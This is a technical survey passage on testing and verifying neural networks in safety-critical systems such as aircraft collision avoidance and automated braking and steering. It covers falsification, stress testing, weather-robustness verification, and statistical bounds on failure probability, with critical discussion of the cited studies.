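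In the undecided box with x₁ from 0.875 to 1 and x₂ from 0.5 to 0.625, 40 per cent of points violate the property. Suppose the first two samples have x₁ = 0.89 and x₁ = 0.93, which give f = 0.78 and f = 0.86. If the algorithm happens to shrink the range of x₁, it moves the lower limit to a random value between the two samples, say 0.91, which raises the share of violations to 56 per cent. If it shrinks the range of x₂ instead, the share stays at 40 per cent, because f does not depend on x₂ in this box.

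On the 45 ACAS Xu networks and ten properties, Das and colleagues found every violation that other tools had reported, in most cases faster than two leading verifiers. Such a search can still miss violations, as SobolBox did on five ACAS Xu properties in the 2026 contest. The points that pass also can't be used to calculate a statistical bound, because the search did not choose them at random. Testers should therefore keep the results of directed searches separate from those of random tests.

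The remaining guide is the model's own uncertainty, shown for instance by a small gap between its two highest scores. Using it requires access to the model's scores, and no published experiment seems to have used it inside undecided boxes. If a property forbids a particular label, a small gap between that label's score and the highest score means that the input is close to a violation, so sampling where the gap is small works much like a directed search. For other properties, uncertainty is less closely tied to violations. A model can break a limit on a steering angle while its predicted probability of collision is close to zero, and a tester who sampled only where the model looked unsure would miss that violation.

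## Using system-level safety limits to choose which model inputs to test

An error in one of a verifier's undecided boxes may have no effect on safety, just as it may have none when two aircraft are far apart. For example, if an emergency braking system's radar has already measured the distance to the car in front, it makes no difference whether the image classifier for its camera recognises that car. An engineer can analyse the whole system to work out which of the model's errors could cause an accident, and test for those first.

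Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue for this change of focus in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They point out that safety requirements concern objects, distances and events over time, so a model's accuracy gives only limited evidence about whether a system meets them. Their paper sets out a research agenda, though, and the experiments come from other work.

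### A perfect classifier and a useless one

Falsification is a search for a run of a system that breaks a requirement. For a car with a camera, the search space is enormous because it includes every possible image. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, divide the search between the classifier and the rest of the vehicle:

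1. Replace the classifier in the simulator with one that is always right, and find the starting situations in which the vehicle stays safe.
2. Do the same with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the situations that are safe in step 1 and unsafe in step 2. These form the region of uncertainty.
4. Look for images that match those situations and that the real classifier gets wrong.
5. Simulate the whole system with the real classifier on those images, and report the runs that break the requirement.

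Steps 1 and 2 involve no images, because the simulator supplies the right or wrong answer directly, so they only have to search over quantities such as speed and distance. Some situations are unsafe even with the perfect classifier because of faults in the brakes or the controller, which retraining the classifier won't fix.

"Always wrong" has a clear meaning when the classifier's output is yes or no, but even then it may not be the worst case. A classifier that flickers between "car" and "no car" might make the controller brake and release repeatedly, which could make a situation unsafe even though it is safe in simulation with both of the artificial classifiers.

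### Scoring a whole run

To decide whether a run was safe, the simulator needs a requirement that covers a period of time. Dreossi and colleagues use signal temporal logic, a language for such requirements. For example,

G[0,20] (speed ≤ 120)

means that the speed is at most 120 at every moment of the first 20 seconds. G stands for "always", and F, in the same position, means "at some moment".

The logic also gives each run a number called its robustness. A positive value means that the run satisfies the requirement, a negative value means that it violates it, and the size of the number is the margin. The rules for calculating it are simple:

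- for a limit such as speed ≤ 120, take 120 minus the speed;
- for "and", take the lower of the two values;
- for "always", take the lowest value over the period;
- for "at some moment", take the highest;
- for "not", change the sign.

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe two runs of a simulated car. With full throttle at first and none later, the speed peaks at 119.6 in the first 20 seconds, so the robustness is about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, the speed reaches 120.2 and the robustness is about −0.2, which is a violation. A pass/fail check would give the first run the same result as a parked car. Robustness also measures how close the run came to a violation, so a search program can adjust the inputs slightly and try again.

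Robustness can mislead when a requirement combines quantities in different units. If one part concerns engine speed in thousands of revolutions per minute and another concerns road speed, which margin is lower may depend more on the units than on the danger. The braking system doesn't have this problem because its requirement is that the distance to the obstacle always stays above zero, so the robustness is the smallest distance in the run, in metres.

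### Two braking systems

In the first case study, a simulated car starts at up to 40 mph and up to 60 metres from a stationary car. The moving car's radar reaches 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relies on the camera and classifier to put it into a warning mode, so the region of uncertainty contains only distances above 30 metres.

Dreossi and colleagues searched for bad images by varying three settings in generated pictures of a car on a desert road, rather than individual pixels. The settings were the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. The distance setting links each picture to a starting situation. They ran two well-known classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on 1,000 pictures and fitted a simple interpolation to each one's outputs as a surrogate. The surrogates were rough. On 300 new pictures, they differed from AlexNet 26 times and from Inception-v3 52 times.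 They were still accurate enough to show that AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, as opposed to cars in either lane.

They then simulated the full system with AlexNet. The table gives the results they report.

| Starting speed | Distance | Obstacle's position in the picture | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | middle | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | middle | −23.86 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | middle | −24.38 |
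| 27 mph | 45 m | right | 9.09 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | left | 12.41 |
| 28 mph | 50 m | not stated | 9.93 |
| 24 mph | 35 m | not stated | 7.40 |
| 25 mph | 45 m | not stated | 7.67 |

A robustness of −24.60 means the simulated car ended up 24.6 metres beyond the point of impact, because the simulator lets the distance fall below zero. At 27 mph and 45 metres, the car crashed when the obstacle was in the middle of the road and stopped in time when it was on the right, where the interpolation predicts AlexNet recognises it.

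The last three rows are misclassifications that did no harm, which would have been hard to identify without a simulation. A car that starts at 24 mph and 35 metres has less time and needs to brake harder than one that starts at 25 mph and 40 metres, yet the first car stopped and the second crashed. This is possibly because the region of uncertainty assumes the classifier is wrong throughout the run, whereas a real one may miss the obstacle in one picture and recognise it in the next.

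Inception-v3 made an isolated error, surrounded by correct answers, that would stand out in a test of the classifier alone. But the picture showed a car 4.88 metres away, a distance at which the radar controls the braking, so the error had no effect on safety.

In the second case study, a car in Udacity's driving simulator had to brake for cows. The classifier was a small network trained on a set of 1,000 images, and it was 95 per cent accurate on the images held back for validation. Dreossi and colleagues varied the cow's position, its rotation and the amount of red in the picture, and found a cluster of misclassified images. When they ran these in the simulator, most caused a collision, but they give no count.

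This second study skipped the perfect and useless classifiers, so only the first study tests the region of uncertainty. The second study shows that the method can separate harmful errors from harmless ones in a handful of cases, but not how many simulations the method saves compared with running every misclassified picture.

### The edges of the region

The region of uncertainty is approximate, because Dreossi and colleagues find it by running the simulator on a sample of starting situations. A grid with steps of 1 mph and 1 metre would need 41 × 61 = 2,501 runs for each of the two artificial classifiers, and could still miss a small unsafe area between its points. A margin around the region and extra simulations along its boundary are therefore sensible. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that a tool able to prove safety for the two simplified systems could turn the method into a proof, but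 leave this for future work.

The region also depends on what the engineer assumes about the rest of the vehicle. The calculation above assumed exact radar measurements. If the radar can fail, errors at 4.88 metres matter again, so the engineer should repeat the calculation with the radar switched off.

With these precautions, testers can use the region to rank the verifier's undecided boxes for testing. For example, a box of images showing a car at 40 metres needs testing before a box of images showing one at 5 metres.

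### Searching the whole system at once

Other methods don't separate the model from the rest of the system. In adaptive stress testing, which Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied to a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, a reinforcement-learning program controls the disturbances in a simulation. It earns rewards for causing a failure by a likely route. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

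maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

where the s are the states of the simulation, the a are the disturbances, P is the probability of the whole sequence and E is the set of failures.

Suppose the disturbances are independent gusts of wind that follow a bell curve. One gust of four standard deviations is then as likely as four gusts of two standard deviations each, if the air is otherwise still. Ten gusts of one standard deviation are about 20 times as likely as either. If all three sequences end in a collision, adaptive stress testing should select the ten mild gusts, which an engineer looking for extreme weather might overlook.

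The system under test can stay a black box, but the simulator has to supply the probability of each disturbance. The search is more efficient if the simulator also reports how close each run came to failing, which *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) calls the miss distance. The search needs many runs, which take a lot of computation in a detailed simulator. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) therefore find failures in a crude simulator first and then adapt them to the detailed one. This took far fewer detailed simulation steps than searching in the detailed simulator from the start.

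Adaptive stress testing finds likely failures, but these may have nothing to do with the learned model. Lee also describes a differential version, which looks for failures that occur in one system and not in another. A tester could run it on two copies of the vehicle, one with the real classifier and one with a perfect classifier. Every failure it found would be one that a better classifier could prevent.

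Falsification tools generally search for the lowest robustness and don't need probabilities. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight of them in a yearly contest. Each tool has ten attempts at every requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The organisers named no winner, because tools that do well on one requirement often do badly on another.

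One of the requirements is a speed limit of 120, which random testing never broke in ten attempts. GLLMPro, which asks the language model GPT-5 for inputs, broke it with its first simulation every time. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built a similar tool and compared it with the entrants of the 2025 contest. Their tool came first or joint first on 14 of 21 requirements, and on six it needed only one simulation in every attempt. The prompt names the inputs, so the language model can use the fact that pressing the throttle makes a car go faster.

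That advantage disappears when the names don't suggest an answer. On a neural network that controls a levitating magnet, the same tool succeeded in one of ten attempts, with a limit of 100 simulations. Random testing succeeded in all ten and needed 39 simulations on average.

The contest also shows that a tool's failure to find a violation is weak evidence that none exists. One benchmark is a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network. None of the tools that tried it in 2026 found a violation. In 2025, the tool FReaK, which didn't enter in 2026, had found one in each of ten attempts, after an average of 45 simulations.

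One entrant, Part-X, estimates with 95 per cent confidence what share of the input space violates a requirement. For a requirement about shifting into second gear, it gave an upper limit of zero, even though it found violations in all ten of its attempts. Random testing needed 74 simulations on average to find a violation of the same requirement, which suggests that more than 1 per cent of the input space violates it. Khandait and colleagues decline to analyse these estimates in depth, and they can't serve as safety evidence until someone explains the discrepancy.

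### How much steering error a car can absorb

Considering a perfect and a useless classifier doesn't help with a network that outputs a steering angle, because the angle can be wrong by any amount in either direction. The engineer needs to know how large an error the car can tolerate. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, calculate such a limit and then use a verifier to check whether bad weather can make a network's error exceed it.

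The experiments used the driving simulator CARLA, on a highway and on an arterial road with tighter corners. The car drives at a constant 20 mph, and a neural network steers it using one camera. Each road has two networks, one trained only in clear conditions and the other trained in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun.

The lane is 3.500 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres. A centred car therefore has

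(3.500 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 m

to spare on each side. Suppose the steering is off by a small constant angle Δδ, in radians. The car's heading then drifts at a rate of (v/L)Δδ, where v is the speed and L the wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles. After t seconds the heading is wrong by (v/L)Δδt, so the car moves sideways at v times that angle. Adding this up over T seconds gives a sideways distance of

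y = v²T²Δδ / (2L)

Setting y to 0.668 metres and solving for the angle gives

Δδ = 2 × 3.005 × 0.668 / (8.94² × 1.85²) ≈ 0.0147 radians

or 0.84 degrees. The network expresses steering as a fraction of its 70-degree limit, so the tolerance is 0.84 / 70 = 0.0120.

Every number here comes from the car or the road except T, which is how long an error lasts. Ghalan and colleagues chose 1.85 seconds by looking at how much steering bias made the car start to leave its lane on the highway, then used the same value for the arterial road. The tolerance is sensitive to T, because T is squared, and equally sensitive to speed. At 40 mph, with the same T, the tolerance would be 0.0030.

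A tester with black-box access can do all of this, as the calculation uses nothing from inside the network.

### Weather with one setting

To keep the verifier away from random-looking images, Ghalan and colleagues reduce the weather to one number. At each camera position they render a clear image and an image in the full condition, and blend them:

x(s) = x_clear + s (x_condition − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1

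At s = 0 the network sees the clear image, at s = 1 the full fog or darkness, and in between a mixture.

They first tried a standard formula for fog. Its images resembled CARLA's fog fairly well, but the network reacted to them far more strongly than to the rendered fog, so they dropped the formula. They also left out rain, because CARLA renders it with a random element that a blend of two fixed images can't represent.

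For each camera position, the verifier CROWN uses bound propagation to calculate an upper bound on how far the steering can move from its value on the clear image. Splitting the range of s into 16 sub-intervals and keeping the worst result tightens this bound. With only four sub-intervals, one of the results was 1.07 times the tolerance.

They then average the steering changes over all positions along the road. If the verifier proves that this average can't exceed a tolerance of 0.0120 in either direction, whatever the strength of the condition at each position, they call the network certified for that condition. This does not mean that an authority has approved it. They first used the worst single image, but that rejected networks that drive well, because a brief steering error that soon reverses hardly moves the car.

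The arterial road has 133 positions. The images are fixed, so the steering at one position doesn't depend on the strength at another, and the highest average is the average of the highest values at each position. A tester with black-box access could therefore try ten strengths at each position and find the worst combination by running the network 1,330 times, without driving all 10¹³³ combinations, which Ghalan and colleagues point out would be far too many. The verifier adds a guarantee for the strengths between those ten.

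### The highway and the arterial road

The table compares the verifier's results with three laps of driving in each condition at full strength. It leaves out clear weather, where the steering change is zero by definition.

| Road and training | Condition | Driving result | Farthest from lane centre | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Fog | stayed in lane | 0.40 m | certified |
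| Highway, clear only | Night | left lane | – | not certified |
| Highway, clear only | Low sun | left lane | – | not certified |
| Highway, mixed | Fog | stayed in lane | 0.11 m | certified |
| Highway, mixed | Night | stayed in lane | 0.26 m | certified |
| Highway, mixed | Low sun | stayed in lane | 0.16 m | certified |
| Arterial, clear only | Fog | left lane | – | not certified |
| Arterial, clear only | Night | left lane | – | not certified |
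| Arterial, clear only | Low sun | left lane | – | not certified |
| Arterial, mixed | Fog | stayed in lane | 0.59 m | not certified |
| Arterial, mixed | Night | stayed in lane | 0.30 m | not certified |
| Arterial, mixed | Low sun | stayed in lane | 0.67 m | certified |

The verifier's results match the driving results in all six highway cases. Some agreement was expected, because Ghalan and colleagues chose both the averaging and the value of T on the highway. The arterial road is the fairer test, and the results match there in four of six cases.

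In the other two, fog and night with the mixed-trained network, the car drove safely but the verifier did not certify it. This was not due to loose bounds, because Ghalan and colleagues found particular sequences of strengths that push the average to 1.18 and 1.21 times the tolerance. In those sequences the strength changes from one camera position to the next, about every 14 metres, whereas the weather stayed the same throughout each lap. No constant strength takes the average out of tolerance. The verifier therefore checked a stricter requirement than the drives did. That requirement may be too strict, since real fog can be patchy but is unlikely to vary in the worst possible order.

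The fog result may still be a fair warning. The car came within 8 centimetres of leaving its lane, and when Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more mixed-weather networks for this road, none passed a somewhat stricter driving test. The night result is harder to defend. There was no certificate for night, but the car stayed within 0.30 metres of the centre. There was one for low sun, where the car drifted 0.67 metres and used up the entire margin.

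### Were the failures between the test cases?

The study mainly claims that verification can find failures at strengths that were not tested by driving. The evidence comes from the arterial network trained only in clear conditions. The table gives this network's average steering change as a multiple of the tolerance, so a value above 1 predicts a failure.

| Condition | At full strength | At the worst constant strength | Laps driven at full strength |
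|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 1.01, at s = 0.41 | all left the lane |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 1.87, at s = 0.60 | all left the lane |

Both conditions would have passed a check done only at full strength, yet the car left its lane in both. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure lay between the test cases.

The failed laps were at full strength (1), where the criterion predicts that the car stays in its lane, so the criterion missed two failures. Nobody drove at 0.41 or 0.60, and the network's behavior at those strengths can't explain why the car left the road at full strength. The verifier was right not to certify these cases, but apparently for the wrong reason. The highway network trained in clear conditions seems to be a third example. In low sun, only a strength that varied along the road could push its average out of tolerance, yet the car left its lane at constant full strength.

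The averaging is the most likely cause. The tolerance describes an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, but the average covers a whole lap, about three and a half minutes on the arterial road. Suppose the steering is wrong by five times the tolerance at two neighbouring positions and correct everywhere else. The average error is then 10/133, or about 0.08, of the tolerance, so the network passes. Over 1.85 seconds, the same steering error would carry the car 3.3 metres sideways. Errors to the left on one stretch also cancel errors to the right on another, although either could take the car out of its lane.

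The tolerance is also based on a car that starts in the centre, with the full 0.668 metres to spare. In clear weather the car strayed 0.42 metres with this network steering, which leaves 37 per cent of the margin. If the fog pushed the car in the same direction at the same place, an error of 0.69 times the tolerance would be more than enough to take it out of the lane.

The figure of 1.01 for fog is too close to the limit of 1 to support a strong conclusion. It would fall below 1 if T were 1.83 seconds instead of 1.85. Ghalan and colleagues report that their highway verdicts hold for a wide range of T, but this doesn't make a value so close to the limit on the other road more reliable. The figure of 1.87 for low sun is a much stronger prediction.

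### Drives that would settle it

Ghalan and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and plan to drive at the intermediate strengths. The obvious first step is to have the clear-trained arterial network drive again in low sun, using blended images at constant strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Three laps at each of the nine new strengths would take 27 laps, and fog would take another 27.

A failure at 0.60 wouldn't be enough to confirm the claim, because the car also fails at full strength (1). Testers should record how far the car gets on each drive before it leaves the lane. If it fails soonest near 0.60 and lasts longer at full strength, the verifier has correctly identified the most dangerous strength. If it fails steadily sooner as the strength rises to 1, the intermediate peak is a product of the averaging, and ordinary testing at full strength would have found the problem.

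A second set of drives should use weather that CARLA renders at intermediate settings, such as thinner fog. The network may not respond to a blend of 41 per cent foggy image and 59 per cent clear image as it would to thin fog, and for low sun the blend overlays a sunlit road on a shaded one. It would be worth comparing the network's steering on the blended and rendered images before the drives, a comparison that the fog formula failed.

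The best test would use a network that stays in its lane at full strength but that the verifier predicts will fail at some weaker constant strength. None of the 12 cases in the table is like this, so the study does not directly test its main claim. If such a network left its lane at the predicted strength, the verifier would have found a failure that testing at full strength missed; otherwise, the prediction would be a false alarm.

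The criterion could also be improved without any driving, by averaging over a moving window of about two seconds. This would match how the tolerance was derived and would still ignore errors in a single image. It would need more images, perhaps one for every control step of 0.2 seconds, because the present camera positions are 1.6 seconds apart. If the new criterion were above 1 at full strength for the laps that failed, and below 1 for the laps that succeeded, its predictions for strengths that nobody has driven would be much more credible.

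## Turning test results into a bound on the failure probability

Undecided boxes, surrogates and system-level safety limits help a tester find inputs where the model fails, or where a failure would matter. An assessor also needs to know how often the model will fail in use. The share of guided tests that fail isn't a measure of that rate, because the tester picked those inputs for the chance that the model would fail on them.

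*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) measured how far the failure rate in a guided test suite can exceed the rate in use. It treated 60,500 images of handwritten digits as the inputs that three classifiers would meet in use, and compared ways of choosing 200 of them to label. Random selection exposed 14.6 errors on average, or 7.3 per cent, close to the 7.2 per cent implied by the classifiers' accuracies. DeepEST, which favours images that the classifier labels with low confidence, exposed 80.5 errors on average, or 40 per cent. A guided suite can also understate the failure rate. In the monotonicity experiments, the surrogate-guided search found no faults in nine models that undirected tests showed to be faulty.

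### Two suites

The tester therefore needs a guided suite to find faults and a separate statistical suite. For the statistical suite, the tester draws inputs independently at random from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs that the model will receive in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, call the two activities debug testing and assessment testing. Only the statistical suite supports a claim about how often the model fails, and only if the tester fixes its size in advance and reports every result.

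The profile is useful for the guided suite too. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) warn in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that a search that ignores the profile may use its test budget on failures that are unrealistic or very rare in use. Repairing those failures does little for reliability. They propose searching for failures that are relatively likely to occur in operation, though their paper offers only an initial design.

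### Reweighting a guided sample

Guided results can still yield a failure rate if the tester knows the probability density q from which the method drew its inputs. This technique is called importance sampling. With p as the density of the operational profile, and f(x) equal to 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the estimate from n tests is

P_fail ≈ (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

In the two-input network from the section on splitting the domain, uniform tests in the undecided eighth of the square fail 42 per cent of the time. The region has an area of one eighth, so q is 8. The profile has density 2(1 − x₁), so a failing test at x₁ = 0.96 has p = 0.08 and counts as 0.08/8 = 0.01 of a failure. In 100 tests, about 42 failures with an average weight of 0.0067 give a failure rate of 0.28 per cent, the same rate as sampling from the profile gave.

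These tests never sample the rest of the square, where q is zero. The verifier has proved that this region contains no failures. Without that proof, the estimate would be unreliable, because it would miss any failures there.

The ideal q would produce only failing inputs, in proportion to how often they occur in use. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) points out that nobody can build it, because that requires knowing which inputs fail and the probability that the tester wants to estimate. Practical methods approximate the ideal q from the failures they find. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses a surrogate to guide the sampling. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer,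 2024) handles systems that make a long series of decisions by letting q depend on the current state. On four such systems, its estimates were more accurate than those from plain random sampling and earlier importance sampling.

These estimates are vulnerable to failures on inputs that the method was unlikely to select. Suppose a classifier is confidently wrong about an image, and the method was 100 times less likely to pick that image than a uniform draw. The image then counts as 100 failures, which raises the estimated failure rate by 50 percentage points in a suite of 200 tests. Guerriero and colleagues saw such jumps, mostly in a method that samples in two stages. In three of their comparisons, that method's error was smaller with 50 tests than with 800. Two simpler weighted methods did much better on the digits, where they exposed about 70 errors in 200 tests and estimated accuracy about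 as well as random sampling.

A gradient search or an optimiser has no known q, so the tester can't reweight its results at all.

### The bound when no test fails

If every test passes, the estimated failure rate is zero, which nobody should believe. The statistical suite supports a more useful statement. If the model fails with probability p on each independent test, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

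p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 passes, the 95 per cent upper bound is therefore 0.001. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that 95 per cent confidence in a bound means that, if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 per cent. It does not mean that the rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below the bound. That probability would depend on what the assessor believed before the tests.

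The number of tests needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate being bounded, so a bound of 10⁻⁵ takes about 300,000 passes. *STADS* (2018) quotes the software-testing researchers Hamlet and Voas, who conjectured that nobody can establish 10⁶ to 10⁸ executions without failure in a reasonable time, and that anything beyond 10⁸ will probably stay untestable. Their conjecture is too pessimistic for a network the size of ACAS Xu, which a computer can run 10⁸ times in minutes, but it still seems right for tests that need a detailed vehicle simulation or a person to label each image.

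### Adding the proofs

Suppose a verifier has proved the property in regions that hold 92 per cent of the operational probability. The tester then draws 3,000 independent inputs from the profile within the other 8 per cent, and all of them pass. The failure rate is zero in the proved regions and at most 0.001 in the rest, so the overall bound is

0.92 × 0 + 0.08 × 0.001 = 0.00008

Without the proofs, the tester would need 3/0.00008 = 37,500 passes for the same bound. About 34,500 of those tests would land in the proved regions, where the proofs already guarantee a pass.

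The tester can also reach this bound without knowing the 92 per cent. The tester draws 37,500 inputs from the profile, looks up which box each one falls in, and runs the model only on the 3,000 or so in undecided boxes. If those pass, all 37,500 count as passes, and the bound is 3/37,500. The proofs reduce the number of model runs but not the number of inputs needed, so they help a lot if each test takes an hour of simulation, but only a little if recorded inputs are scarce.

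The bound relies heavily on the verifier being sound. If an assessor rejects the proofs, the 3,000 tests provide no evidence about the other 92 per cent of use.

Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, combine proofs and tests in a more general bound that also works when some tests fail. The bound is the observed error rate plus an allowance. With 3,000 tests and 95 per cent confidence, the allowance is 2.2 percentage points without proofs and 1.6 points when proofs cover 92 per cent. It would still be about 1.6 points with full coverage, where they acknowledge that their closed formula isn't optimal. When no test fails, the 3/n rule gives a much tighter bound of 0.1 per cent, even without proofs.

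Their analysis requires the proved region to be independent of the test sample, and this condition applies to the simple method as well. A tester who chooses the regions after seeing the results could, even unintentionally, end up with undecided boxes that happened to receive many passing tests. The tester should therefore finalize the map of proved and undecided regions before drawing the statistical suite.

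### How well the tester knows the 92 per cent

Walker and Lomuscio assume the probability of the proved region is known and leave its estimation to future work. If the tests in the undecided region come from a separate generator or simulator, the tester has to estimate that probability from data. Suppose 920 of 1,000 recorded inputs fall in proved boxes. To keep 95 per cent confidence overall, the tester can allow a 2.5 per cent chance of error in each of the two estimates, the undecided share and the failure rate within it. The undecided share is then at most about 9.9 per cent, the failure rate is at most 3.69/3,000 = 0.00123, and the bound on the failure probability rises from 0.00008 to about 0.00012.

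If the engineers have written the profile as an explicit distribution, they can calculate the share instead. The probabilistic verifier by Li and colleagues divides the input space with regression trees fitted to samples near the safety boundary, and uses probability to decide which pieces to refine first. The same priority makes sense here because the bound is proportional to the undecided probability, so the best box to prove next is one the system often enters, even if it is small.

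Errors in the profile can make the bound far less accurate than sampling error does. If the system enters the undecided region twice as often as the profile predicts, the bound doubles. If 1 per cent of real use consists of situations the profile leaves out, and the model fails in all of them, the failure probability is about 0.01, or 125 times the bound. Running more statistical tests from the same wrong profile doesn't protect against these errors, but proofs offer some protection, because the model can't violate the property in a proved region however often the system goes there.

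### Estimating reliability from an operational profile

Dong and colleagues build the profile into a reliability model for classifiers. They divide the input domain into small cells and calculate

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

where λ is the probability of misclassifying a random input in use, Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the misclassification rate within the cell. The worked case above is the same sum with two cells.

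The method has four steps. It first makes the cells smaller than the shortest distance between two examples with different labels, so that each cell should have a single correct label. It then smooths the recorded inputs into a density to get each Opᵢ, and runs the model on random points in each cell to get λᵢ. Finally, it adds up the products and their variances. Formal proofs can replace some of the sampling. If a verifier has proved part of a cell, the tester can count the unproved remainder as failing. (The paper says to use the proved share, which must be a slip.)

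In their main example, Dong and colleagues use points on a square as inputs and divide the square into 62,500 cells. They estimate the failure probability λ at 0.0049, but the model's ordinary test error is 0.018, almost four times as high. They take this difference to mean that the model is robust. Yet they also assume that their data represent the operational profile, in which case the test error is already an estimate of λ.

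Cells with no labelled data may explain part of the difference. For these cells, the method takes the model's own majority answer as the correct label, so a cell in which the model is always wrong appears to have no errors.

The reported uncertainty also needs checking. The 97.5 per cent upper limit in this example is 0.004899, barely above the estimate. The formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, so the listed variance of 0.000004 would give a limit of 0.0088. Either the column contains standard deviations or the calculation omits a square root.

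The method also assumes that inputs are uniform within a cell and that the estimates for different cells are independent. Dong and colleagues concede that the assumption about the data often fails, because developers tend to collect balanced training sets in which rare classes are over-represented. For images, there are far too many cells, so they estimate the profile in the latent space of a generator and evaluate only a random sample of cells. On handwritten digits, a few cells accounted for much of the weight, and the upper limit was loose.

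### What a proof about a surrogate is worth

A tester with black-box access may have a proof that a surrogate satisfies the property everywhere. The model can then violate the property only where it disagrees with the surrogate, so

P(model violates the property) ≤ P(model and surrogate disagree)

This inequality would bound the real model's failure probability if the tester knew the right-hand side. To estimate it, the tester has to draw inputs from the profile, run the model and compare its outputs with the surrogate's. Each run also shows whether the model violates the property. Since every violation is a disagreement, there can't be more violations than disagreements, so a bound computed from the violations is always at least as tight as one computed from the disagreements.

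Suppose the surrogate agrees with the model on 2,940 of 3,000 inputs, and the model satisfies the property on all of them. The disagreement rate could be as high as 0.025, so the surrogate's proof bounds the failure probability at that value. The 3/n rule gives a bound of 0.001 from the same runs, without a surrogate or a solver. If the surrogate and the model had agreed on every input, both methods would have given 0.001.

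Proofs about a surrogate add almost nothing to a statistical claim, and this also holds for properties that relate two inputs. With n runs, the tester can check n/2 pairs directly, which gives a bound of 6/n on the failure probability. If the tester instead uses the runs to compare the model with its surrogate, the best possible bound on the probability that they disagree is 3/n for each input. They can disagree on either input of a pair, so the bound for the pair is again 6/n.

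### Prior confidence and dependent tests

An assessor often has other reasons to trust a model, such as the record of similar systems. Bayesian statistics can include them, but it normally requires a full probability distribution for the failure rate before testing, which is hard to justify. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only part of a belief and the method finds the least favourable distribution that fits it. Suppose the assessor has confidence a that the failure rate is at most t. After n passes, the guaranteed confidence that the rate is at most b is

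a(1 − t)ⁿ / [a(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

In the undecided region of the worked case, b is 0.001. An assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that the failure rate there is below 0.0001 needs about 830 passed tests to be 95 per cent confident that it is below b. An assessor who starts with 50 per cent confidence needs about 3,270, slightly more than the 3,000 given by the 3/n rule. Because a strong prior can replace most of the tests, the assessor needs separate evidence to justify it.

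In this framework, a failure sharply reduces confidence, and the number of further passes needed to restore it depends on whether the assessor knows the failure's type. In one scenario, a monitor in an autonomous vehicle makes about 9 × 10¹¹ classifications without failure and then one error. If the assessor knows whether the error was a false alarm or a missed hazard, and can rule out that either type is almost impossible, restoring 95 per cent confidence takes about 10¹³ further passes. An analysis that ignores the type gives a figure of about a thousandth of that. If the assessor can't rule out that one type is almost impossible, no number of passes is enough.

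These results apply to the most sceptical assessor consistent with the stated beliefs, and the monitor's target failure rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ is only illustrative. They are still a good reason for testers to record the type of every failure.

Salako and Muhammad also examine the assumption that tests are independent. In their example, if the assessor has any doubt about it, the guaranteed confidence first rises with the number of passes and later falls towards zero. A very long run of successes could mean that the system has been in an easy stretch of conditions. For a camera that takes ten pictures a second, 3,000 consecutive pictures cover only five minutes of one drive, so they should not count as 3,000 independent tests.

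### "Bounding the Black Box"

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a regulatory certification procedure that needs only the model's inputs and outputs. An authority first sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a range of disturbances, ε, such as glare or sensor noise. The developer then uses two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper bound on the failure probability, and the model passes if the bound is no higher than δ.

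RoMA starts from one image the model classifies correctly and makes random altered copies within ε. For each copy, it records the highest score the model gives to a wrong label. If these scores follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a transformation, RoMA uses the distribution to calculate how often the model would choose a wrong label. gRoMA averages the results over many images of one category and bounds the sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average can stray from its true value.

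Publishing δ before the test is a strength because the developer can't adjust the target to fit the result. Levy and Perl also report that RoMA's results on ACAS Xu networks were within 1 per cent of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes instead of hours.

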